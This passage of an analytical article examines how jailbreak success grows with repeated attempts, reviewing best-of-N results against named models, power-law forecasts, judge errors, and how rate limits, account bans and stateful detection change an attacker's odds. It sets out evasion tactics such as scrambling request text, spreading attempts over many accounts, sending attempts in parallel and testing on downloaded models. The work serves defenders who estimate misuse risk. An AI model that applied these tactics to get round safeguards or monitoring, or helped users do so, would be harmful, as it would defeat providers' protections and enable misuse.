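*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law itself is wrong. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, so very hard requests become rare faster than any power law allows, and the exponent keeps rising with k. On Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, he measured an exponent of about 0.1 at two attempts and above 2 at several hundred. He fitted both his model and Feng and colleagues' Beta model to the first 100 variations of each of 400 requests, then compared their predictions with the results at up to 10,000 variations. His model's predictions of the remaining share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

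A human check found that only 14% of the answers flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, but his model also performed better with stricter judges. If the exponent rises, forecasts that assume a fixed one would underestimate patient attackers, as SABER's tend to. But Biroli's evidence comes from two small models, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the request, which someone typing into a chatbot can't do. SABER's predictions for up to 1,000 attempts match its own data well, so the dispute matters most for attackers who can make many more attempts.

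### When even the safest request carries some risk

A power law requires some requests with p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out what happens when there are none. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe answer that any request approaches. If μ is zero, some requests are almost perfectly safe and the power law holds. If μ is above zero, every request has a minimum risk of 1 − e^(−μ), and for large k the remaining share of requests is approximately

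C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where C is a constant and ν plays the same role as b. The last factor shrinks exponentially, so it eventually overwhelms the power law, however small μ is.

For example, suppose every request has a p of at least 0.1%. At most 37% of requests can remain after 1,000 attempts, and at most 0.005% after 10,000. On the mixed system, which has no such minimum, half of the requests remain after 10,000.

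Halder and colleagues found the power law when they sampled Llama and OLMo models repeatedly without any attack text. They then added text written by automated attack methods to the harmful requests, a kind of jailbreak they call prompt injection. With the added text, success against Llama 3.2 3B grew exponentially, much faster than under the power law. A stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law even under attack. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Halder and colleagues interpret these results to mean that a strong enough attack on a weak enough model leaves no request safe, while a weaker attack barely affects some requests.

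Biroli accepts the mathematics but doubts that the experiments reveal a minimum risk. Any test set is finite, so it contains a hardest request with some particular p. Once k is well above 1/p for that request, attacks on almost all the others have succeeded and the remaining share shrinks exponentially, even if a larger test set would have included harder requests. When he took random subsets of his 400 requests, the exponential decline started later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. The same explanation could account for the effect of attack text, because a stronger attack raises p on the hardest request and brings the exponential decline within the range researchers measure.

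An inaccurate judge can also create a minimum, because its false positives keep the measured p above zero on every request. On Qwen2.5 3B, Biroli's most lenient judge recorded at least 90 successes in 10,000 attempts for every request. When he required two judges to agree, 39 of the 400 requests never succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open whether some of the extra successes in its repeated sampling were incoherent answers that happened to pass the judge.

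### What the average means for one target

An average does limit how many weak targets there can be. If p averages 1%, at most one request in ten can have p of 10% or more, and at most one in a hundred can succeed every time, since otherwise those requests alone would push the average above 1%. The average also gives the expected number of successes when an attacker tries each of many targets once. Combined with the convexity argument, it caps the share of requests that will succeed within k attempts by an attacker who doesn't learn.

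None of this determines the risk to any one target, because the cap applies to the average over targets. An attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts against a target with p of 10%, while the formula with p = 1% predicts 9.6%. A defender who has to protect one specific secret, or prevent help with one specific weapon, needs to know where that case lies in the distribution. So does a company that deploys an agent for one task, because published averages cover many tasks.

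A provider that wants to avoid even one harmful answer across millions of conversations needs to focus on the requests most likely to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes tracking the highest probability of an undesired behaviour among the queries seen so far, and using its growth to forecast how long a deployment can continue at low risk. The nearly impossible requests that determine the power law have almost no effect on this forecast, because the first harmful answer will probably come from an easy request.

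Even for a single request, p depends on the wording and on the attack's settings. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a rewording raises p from 0.001% to 1%, the average number of attempts needed drops from 100,000 to 100. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested one automated attack on the open model Mistral 7B with three different sets of instructions for the attacking program. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%, so many requests that resisted the best set were vulnerable to one that was weaker on average.

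To learn about one target request, a tester therefore has to attack it repeatedly. To show with 95% confidence that its per-attempt success rate p is below 1%, the tester needs 299 independent attempts that all fail, and the bound covers only the wordings and attack settings used. If 299 failed attempts are spread over 299 requests, they give the same bound on the average success rate but almost no information about any one request.

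## How limits, detection and bans change the arithmetic

The calculations so far took the number of attempts as given, but a company that runs a model can limit it, most simply with a hard cap. If the system permanently blocks an attacker after m attempts, the chance of a breach is at most 1 − (1 − p)^m, however patient the attacker is.

Bank cards rely on a limit on PIN guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could keep guessing would be certain to find it. If the bank assigned the PIN at random and the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, the thief's chance of guessing the PIN is 3 in 10,000.

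NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), applies the same idea to logins. After 100 failures in a row on one account, the system must disable whatever was used to log in, such as a password or a code generator. NIST chose 100 by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The limit is 10 guesses for a PIN that a device checks locally. Such a PIN can be as short as four digits, which gives the attacker a 1 in 1,000 chance.

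The way failures are counted can make a cap ineffective. Under NIST's rules, sending a fresh code must not reset the count, or an attacker could ask for a new code after every 99 failures and never reach the limit. But a successful login by the owner normally resets it. Suppose an attacker already has someone's password, and the owner logs in with a code once a day. If the attacker makes 99 guesses at the code between logins, they make about 36,000 guesses in a year and have a 3.5% chance of getting in.

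A defence that stops 99% of attempts is much weaker than a four-digit PIN under the same attempt limits. With p = 1%, an attacker succeeds 3% of the time with three attempts and 63% of the time with a hundred. That is about as strong as a two-digit PIN, and matching the bank card would require stopping 99.99% of attempts. Some current defences stop about 99%. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller model that screens for misuse, blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If p is 1%, a provider that wants to keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% can allow only five attempts.

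The 3 in 10,000 chance also depends on the PIN being random, and people often choose their own. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* surveyed over 1,100 bank customers and found that about 23% used a date as their PIN. Nearly a third of those used their own birthday, and almost everyone carries something showing their birthday in the same wallet as the card. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hard are PINs to guess?*, a summary by the researchers, puts a thief's chance at around 9% if the thief knows the birthday and guesses as well as possible. Banning the 100 most common PINs lowers the chance to about 0.2% for a thief who doesn't know the birthday, but only to about 5% for one who does. A cap on attempts therefore protects much less against someone who knows which guesses to make first, such as a jailbreaker who starts with wordings that have worked elsewhere.

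### Whose account the counter is on

A PIN counter limits guesses against the account under attack, so a thief gets no extra guesses by opening another account. A jailbreaker, however, can reach the same model from any account. If the provider allows five attempts per account and p is 1%, an attacker with twenty accounts has a hundred attempts and is back to a 63% chance of at least one success.

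The bank also knows what to count, because every wrong PIN is a failed guess. A cap on jailbreak attempts needs some way to detect them, which is harder. When a model refuses a question about overdoses, the person asking may be an attacker or a nurse. When a jailbreak works, the provider may not notice, because the model and its filters missed it.

Indirect prompt injection is closer to the PIN in that the attempts arrive in the victim's inbox, so a counter there would apply no matter who sent them. But if the assistant shut down after a few suspicious emails, anyone could disable it by sending some. Login systems have the same weakness, and according to a NIST rule reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, most automatic lockouts are temporary because permanent ones would let attackers keep legitimate users out.

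### Slowing the attacker down

A temporary lockout works as a rate limit, restricting how many attempts an attacker can make in an hour or a day but not the total. OWASP, which publishes security standards for web software, asks in *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks* that no account allow more than 100 failed logins an hour. NIST's limit is also 100, but because OWASP's is hourly, an attacker can still try every four-digit PIN in just over four days.

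Against a defence that blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. Those attempts take 46 days at ten a day and less than five hours at 100 an hour, but the overall chance of success is the same.

The delay still helps if the attacker gives up or the provider fixes the weakness in the meantime. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) bases its risk estimate on how long an attacker must spend evading the safeguards and how many people would be willing to spend that long. Its hypothetical developer retrains the safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so an attacker limited to ten attempts a day would face a different system each day, and p might fall over time.

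Clymer and colleagues also allow the developer a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches its limit, a period they call arbitrary. In one of their simulations, which uses example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the limit after someone releases a jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards, so responding within a month is fast enough. They say a month would be too slow if such a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

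### A race between success and closure

Detection changes the final probability because it can end the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the account closed with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker where they were. Let S be the chance that success comes first. The attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability 1 − p − d, starts again from the same position, so

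S = p + (1 − p − d) × S, which gives S = p/(p + d).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 10% chance of being detected and getting the attacker banned (d), the attacker's overall chance of success (S) is 1/11, or about 9%. Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed. Only the ratio of p to d matters, so a provider that makes attacks ten times less likely to succeed gains nothing if it also becomes ten times less likely to detect them.

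An attacker who can open new accounts can start over after each ban. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding and probability *d* of getting the account banned instead, the chance of at least one success with *a* accounts is 1 − (*d*/(*p* + *d*))^*a*.

| Per attempt | 1 account | 10 accounts | 25 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, d = 1% | 50% | 99.9% | about 100% | about 100% |
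| p = 1%, d = 10% | 9% | 61% | 91% | 99.99% |
| p = 1%, d = 50% | 2% | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| p = 0.1%, d = 10% | 1% | 9% | 22% | 63% |

In the last row, each account has about a 1% chance of success, so a hundred accounts give an attacker the same 63% chance of at least one success as a hundred attempts did without detection. Under strong detection, the attacker is limited by the number of accounts rather than the number of attempts.

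The model assumes that the provider closes an account the first time it catches an attempt. Many services are more lenient. In Clymer and colleagues' example, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, and only then a ban. If the provider waits for r flags, one account gives the attacker the same chance of success as r accounts that close at the first flag. With p = 1% and d = 10%, waiting for three flags raises the attacker's chance of success per account from 9% to 25%, and waiting for ten raises it to 61%.

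Even a lenient ban policy can matter more than a rate limit. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), a paper on attacks against image filters, gives the example of the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. If the suspension comes after 10 violations, an attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts.

Detection also changes what a success costs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that counting an attacker's queries is misleading when some are far more expensive than others. Their formula for the cost of an attack is

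Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the small price of each one, Q_flagged the number that the system flags, and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flag, such as replacing a suspended account. With p = 1% and d = 10%, an attacker averages 100 attempts and 10 lost accounts per success. At one cent per attempt and $5 per replacement account, that is $1 for the attempts and $50 for the accounts.

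### Retries leave evidence

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to detection. If a detector flags each attempt with probability d = 10%, the chance of at least one flag in 44 attempts is 1 − 0.9^44, or 99%. An attacker with p = 1% would have a 36% chance of success in the same 44 attempts, even if nobody acted on the flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks, points out that some methods designed to be stealthy still trigger a few hundred flags, which is plenty to alert a defender.

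A detector that stores earlier attempts can also find patterns that no single attempt shows. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tested this on a program that labels images in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker tries to make the program mislabel an image by altering it slightly, which takes thousands of queries with nearly identical images. The detector stores each user's recent queries and flags a new one if it is too similar to the 50 closest earlier ones. The best attack they found worked 76% of the time, but it set off the detector an average of 97 times per success. If every detection closed an account, the attacker would need about 97 accounts to produce one altered image.

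*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same approach for language models. The provider keeps a record of each user's queries and the model's responses, and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. This works only while the provider keeps the records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a 30-day retention period at Anthropic, intended partly to catch abuse spread over many requests.

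Evidence of an attack is of little use if the provider acts on it too late. At p = 1%, an attacker who makes 500 attempts before the account is closed has a 99% chance of success, and a program sending one attempt per second can make that many in under nine minutes. Rate limits are much more valuable when combined with detection, because they determine how many attempts an attacker can make before the provider acts. During a one-day review, an attacker limited to ten attempts a day has a 9.6% chance of at least one success, while one limited to 100 an hour can make 2,400 attempts and is almost certain to succeed.

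A provider may still choose to delay a ban briefly, because an attacker whose account closes immediately learns which query set off the detector and can avoid similar ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest closing accounts only at preset query counts, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then gets at most 10% more queries from each account, which would reduce the number of accounts needed for their best attack from 97 to about 88.

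### The cost of false alarms

Detectors also flag honest users. Suppose a provider has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers who make 44 attempts each. A detector that flags 10% of attempts will flag 99 of the attackers at least once. If it also flags 1% of the honest users over the same period, that adds 9,999 people, so closing every flagged account would shut out about a hundred honest users for each attacker.

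Waiting for a second flag before banning an account would help a great deal if false alarms were random. The detector would flag about 94 attackers twice, but only about 50 honest users. Waiting also raises an attacker's chance of success per account from 9% to 17%.

In practice, false alarms fall mostly on certain users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would catch many legitimate ones, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It did so because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut blocked biology queries by about 85% in its tests. A virologist who used the model daily at launch could have collected dozens of flags, while someone who only wrote poetry would have collected none, so a second or third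 flag is weak evidence that a virologist is misusing the model.

Similarity detectors have the same problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary images and accept that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary images has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

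Providers can respond to flags with something milder than a ban. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and passed the affected queries to a less capable model. At that rate, closing an account at every trigger would have been far too harsh. Rerouting is a minor inconvenience for an honest user, but an attacker can try again unless the provider also counts repeated triggers and acts on them.

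### Attempts that a counter misses

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The developer then can't see or limit the attempts, and an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt can make 459 attempts in an afternoon. Chen, Carlini and Wagner exclude this case from their defence for the same reason. NIST also treats stolen password files as a separate case. Websites can't limit guesses made on an attacker's own machine, so NIST requires them to store passwords in a scrambled form that makes each guess slow to check. Language models have no obvious equivalent, because anything that slows an attacker's queries also slows those of honest users.

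Downloaded models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones, but the gap is small. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. An attacker can also develop an attack on a downloaded model and send only the finished version to a hosted one. If the attack works there too, the hosted service receives one attempt instead of hundreds.

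Counters also miss attempts that an attacker spreads over many victims. A thief with 10,000 stolen cards and three guesses at each random PIN has a 95% chance of opening at least one, even if every counter works perfectly. When people choose their own PINs, the thief needs far fewer cards. Help Net Security's *Self-selected PINs aren't that hard to guess* quotes Anderson's estimate that a thief can guess the PIN for one in every 18 stolen wallets, or one in 11 at banks that allow PINs like 1234. Likewise, if an attacker sends one malicious email to each of a thousand inboxes, the counter on each inbox reaches only one.

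Someone who can see all the inboxes might still notice a thousand similar emails. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends this kind of monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across a provider's traffic instead of judging each interaction alone. It would also help against a jailbreaker who divides attempts among several accounts. But if an attacker spreads the emails over companies whose assistants come from different providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern.

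Finally, an attacker can make many attempts at the same time. The formula p/(p + d) assumes that the provider can close the account between attempts. If an attacker sends a hundred attempts at once and the provider reacts only after answering them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% whatever d is. Limiting how many requests an account can have in progress prevents this on one account, but an attacker with a hundred accounts can send one attempt from each.

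### What still holds attackers back

An attacker who can't see the outcome of each attempt is at a disadvantage. The formula doesn't require feedback, so sending 299 emails blindly at p = 1% still gives a 95% chance of at least one success. But the sender can't tell a near miss from an email that a filter deleted before the assistant read it. If the filter deletes everything from that sender after the first flag, as many as 298 of the emails may not count as attempts, because the assistant never reads them.

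Injectors also may not know what they are attacking. Researchers who measure p usually know which model the agent runs on and which tools it has. An outsider targeting one company's custom assistant has to guess, and an email telling the assistant to use a tool it doesn't have will fail however often the attacker sends it. This protection is much weaker for products that anyone can buy, since the attacker can practise on their own copy.

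The main obstacle for jailbreakers is getting new accounts, which a provider can make harder by requiring a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately from that of other safeguards. One group of testers attacks the model without being banned, but is told when a ban would have happened. Each time, the group has time added to its score. A second group determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If each new account takes two hours, the ten replacements in the earlier example add 20 hours to the average attack.

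Published estimates of the number of accounts an attacker needs are often in the tens or hundreds. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one defence forced attackers trying to copy a model by querying it to open up to 65 accounts. The provider may also recognise a returning attacker by a payment card or a familiar style of attack. If d is 10% on the first account but rises to 50% on the next nine, the chance of success with ten accounts is 24%, compared with 61% if d stays at 10%.

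UK AISI's automated attack on two leading companies' safeguards used 660,000 to 800,000 queries, which cost only $210 to $330. But it ran on accounts that were exempt from bans, and the repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts closed. If an ordinary account lasted a thousand queries, the same attack would need at least 660 accounts. At $5 each, they would cost $3,300, ten times as much as the queries.

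## Experiments that resample or rephrase the same request

The jailbreaking data behind the power law came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those about copyright. For each attempt, a program scrambled the letters inside some words, changed capitals at random and occasionally replaced a character. The result looked like very careless typing, but people could still read it. The program sent up to 10,000 variations of each request, stopping early if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, marked an answer as harmful.

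To reduce false alarms, the program ignored flagged answers that had 50 words or fewer, mostly repeated the request, or contained phrases typical of a model trying to decipher garbled text. The researchers then read every remaining flagged answer and accepted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of requests, or one in 159, when each was sent once and unaltered. When the requests were repeated with random variations, a far higher share succeeded at least once. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

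| Model | 100 variations | 1,000 variations | 10,000 variations | Cost of 100 variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $13 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $34 |

The attack also succeeded on 52% of requests against an open model with circuit breaking, a training method meant to interrupt a model once it starts producing harmful content. It succeeded on 94% against an ordinary Llama model of the same size. It is unclear whether the paper's costs are for one request or all 159. These costs include the judge, which accounts for 95% of the total on the cheapest models, so an attacker who read the answers personally would pay much less.

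The figures for small budgets are probably too high because of how the researchers drew their curves. They ran the attack once per request, then repeatedly shuffled the recorded outcomes and averaged the results, a form of bootstrapping. Suppose a request first succeeded on attempt 1,000. Shuffling puts that success among the first 100 attempts a tenth of the time, so the request adds a tenth of a success to the 100-attempt figure, even though the real run had none by then. The paper reports that first successes were spread roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. With that spread, shuffling would account for about ten percentage points of the 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures at 10,000 attempts don't have this problem and are, if anything, slightly low, because the researchers didn't resume a run after rejecting the answer that had stopped it.

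Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rates. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text attacks and 4.6 across text, image and speech attacks. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack. The researchers attributed this to their assumption that a request with no success in 1,000 attempts would never succeed. Giving those requests a small chance of success reduced the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3.3 points to 0.9, but it made the forecasts for image attacks on two of the more robust models 26 and 32 points too high.

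Requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the request. The correlations with the circuit-breaking model were only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that it resists a somewhat different set of requests.

### What rewording adds to resending

Each random variation of a request gives the attacker both a new wording and a new random draw of the answer. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. Within 500 attempts, variations succeeded on 66% of requests against GPT-4o, 57% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 23% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates were 3.5 to 22 times those from resending the original, depending on the model. The percentages come from the paper's cost table; its main text appears to swap the figures for GPT-4o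 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Changing the temperature had less effect than changing the wording. At temperature zero, resending an unaltered request gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varying the request still worked. Over 10,000 attempts, its success rate was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature one for Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

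The random draw still matters, because most variations that succeed once don't work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times at temperature one, they got harmful answers about 20% of the time across text, images and speech. For text, the average ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature zero, a prompt tended to work either nearly every time or hardly ever.

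Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't find wordings that work dependably, but the wording clearly matters too. If every variation of a request had the same 0.1% chance of success, one that had worked once would work again only 0.1% of the time. A repeat rate of 20% means that the search tends to find variations that are much more likely to succeed than average. An attacker who has found one can expect another harmful answer after about five more attempts, even if the first took a thousand.

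Biroli estimates how many times an attacker can usefully resend the same variation. In his model, another answer to the same variation at first helps as much as a new variation, but it helps less once the number of answers per variation nears a limit that depends on the target. He fits this limit at about 6 answers for Qwen2.5 3B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B, but fewer than 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Since scrambling letters with a program takes almost no effort, an attacker usually has little reason to resend the same text.

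The type of defence also determines which kind of retry works. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences on small open models. SAGE instructs the model to assess a request for harm before answering it, while the other defence is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. A fixed classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, so resending a blocked request achieves nothing. With SAGE, the model generates both the verdict and the answer again on each attempt, so the verdict can change.

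This difference affected the results on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers disguised each of 100 requests in a fixed way and made 100 attempts at each. SAGE stopped 99.8% of the attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so about 20 times as many attempts got past the classifier. But 12 requests succeeded at least once against SAGE, compared with 10 against the classifier. The classifier's failures came from a few requests that succeeded on nearly half of their attempts, while the roughly 20 harmful answers that SAGE let through were spread over more requests.

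On Llama 3.1 8B, changing the text between attempts raised the number of requests that succeeded against a classifier from 13 to 57 out of 100, with the disguise otherwise the same. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the safety check separate from the model's answer so that resending a request can't change the verdict, but their results imply that this protects mainly against resending the same text.

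In the first version of their experiment, they sent the same disguised text 100 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. They later realised that they had counted one attempt 100 times, and reran everything at temperature one. They now recommend that testers check how many distinct answers each request produces, while allowing for defences that return a standard refusal.

### Retries multiply the judge's errors

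A judge's false alarms build up by the same formula as an attacker's successes. If its errors are independent and it wrongly passes a share f of failed attempts, the chance of at least one false success in k failures is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge with a 1% false-positive rate. With 50 attempts per request, it would report success on 39.5% of requests even if every attack had failed. To keep that figure below 5% with 10,000 attempts per request, the judge would have to mark fewer than one in 195,000 failed answers as successful.

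The judge's false positives do more harm when a run stops at the first flagged answer, because one can end the run before a real success occurs. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and the judge wrongly passes 1% of failures. Even if the judge never misses a real success, only about 9% of stopped runs will have ended on one. Human review corrects the recorded result, but the attack would have to continue to show whether the model resists the request.

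When Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 repeatedly without changing it, the success rate was 50% under their strictest judge, 80% under a trained classifier, and 100% under a judge that looked only for refusal phrases. Some of the answers without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request.

In the same study, the arrangement of attempts changed which attack looked stronger. Against Vicuna, another small open model, an attack that wraps requests in fiction succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites requests succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds. When the researchers allowed the fictional attack five answers per request and cut the rewriting attack to a single search of five rounds, the fictional attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The starting points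 changed along with the number of answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reversal was due to the number alone.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that best-of-N is particularly prone to inflated results. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers that one automated judge had already marked as harmful. On a balanced selection of these, four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. They would probably do better on ordinary refusals, which the study left out because they are easier to recognise. But the hard cases matter most here, because best-of-N searches through thousands of answers and picks the ones a judge flags.

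Testers can correct a success rate if people check a sample of the flagged answers. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) counts a request with m flagged answers as 1 − (1 − q)^m of a success, where q is the fraction of flagged answers that are actually harmful. In Biroli's audit, q was 14% for his main judge and 79% for another. With the main judge, a request with one flagged answer would count as 14% of a success, and one with ten as 78%. The method assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a request, ten flags are hardly better evidence than one.

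Judges also miss successful attacks. In Biroli's audit, about 3% of the answers that both judges passed as safe were harmful (plausible range 1% to 9%). The judges passed most answers, so even a small miss rate could hide many successful attacks. Correcting only for false alarms may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Even an accurate judge may apply a low standard for success. Zhang and colleagues' disguised attack succeeded against SAGE on 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests on three models. When they counted only responses with operationally useful detail, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1. An attacker who needs working instructions would have a much lower p than the first set of numbers suggests.

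### Attacks that work once

Monteuuis and colleagues object to counting a jailbreak as successful after a single harmful verdict. They tested four attacks, including best-of-N, on five open models, and found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row. The biggest drop was for best-of-N against Llama 3.1 70B. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which one model rewrites prompts for another, fell from 96% to 80%.

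They present this as evidence that jailbreaks are unreliable, but most of it reflects inconsistency in the judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rates as requiring one. Under the ten-verdict rule, another attack's measured success rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. The drop therefore came from the judge's varying verdicts on borderline answers. Hughes and colleagues' test of resending successful prompts is better evidence that the attacks themselves are unreliable.

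An unreliable prompt can still be likely to succeed eventually. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, but only about a 0.0006% chance of working all ten times. An attacker who wants a single document, such as a phishing email or a piece of malware, needs only one success, so the 97% figure is the relevant one.

Reliability matters more to someone who sells a jailbreak to others, or who has only one chance, such as an attacker who hides instructions in an email that the victim's assistant will read once. A long project might need many harmful answers, but the attacker can retry each step. At 30% per attempt, twenty answers would take about 67 attempts on average, provided the attacker can recognise a good answer. Attackers can also search for more reliable prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts during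 the search raised success under the strict test by 12 to 30 points.

### Newer models and classifiers

Best-of-N still works on some models with little protection. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reproduced its random changes to spelling and capitalization and succeeded within 100 attempts on 89% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, 92% against Qwen2.5 7B and 62% against Gemma 2 9B. With the SAGE defense in place, the rates fell to 3%, 0% and 0%. Safety training can also reduce the success rate, though not to zero. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a new training method tested on two old, small models cut success after 7,200 variations from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma 2 2B.

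There is less evidence for models that reason before answering. The conference version of the best-of-N paper, Hughes and colleagues (2025), adds OpenAI's o1 to the systems the attack works on. In an online discussion of the paper, *best of n jailbreaking*, someone who appears to be one of its authors reported a success rate of 69.2% after 3,000 attempts on the smaller o1-mini, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini. All these models are now outdated.

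Franco (2026) tested more recent models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applying six fixed ways of disguising text to 7,826 harmful requests. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) against Claude Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed. The disguises included encodings and role-play templates, so this isn't a replication of best-of-N, but it suggests that simple changes to the text now rarely work on the first try.

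Rewording a request as a persuasive appeal worked more often. With one attempt per request, these appeals succeeded 3.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different model to write the appeals in the Fable 5.1 tests, which may explain part of the increase.

These rates do not measure what would happen after thousands of attempts. For Fable 5, the convexity argument implies that the average success rate of repeated attempts of the same kind is at most about 3.6% after 100 attempts. After 10,000, it could be anywhere from 0.04% to about 97%, depending on how much p varies between requests.

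Classifiers may be a bigger obstacle to random variation than refusal training is. In an experiment in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), a best-of-N search using random text failed to converge on an attack that got past a classifier. That is only one experiment, and a statistical guarantee for a classifier may not cover retries. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies the risk of a language model that screens inputs, but states that the certificate doesn't apply to someone who keeps sending variations. Its separate best-of-N test counts an attempt as successful if the screen lets it through, so the test doesn't show whether the model behind the screen would have complied.

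### What the tests leave out

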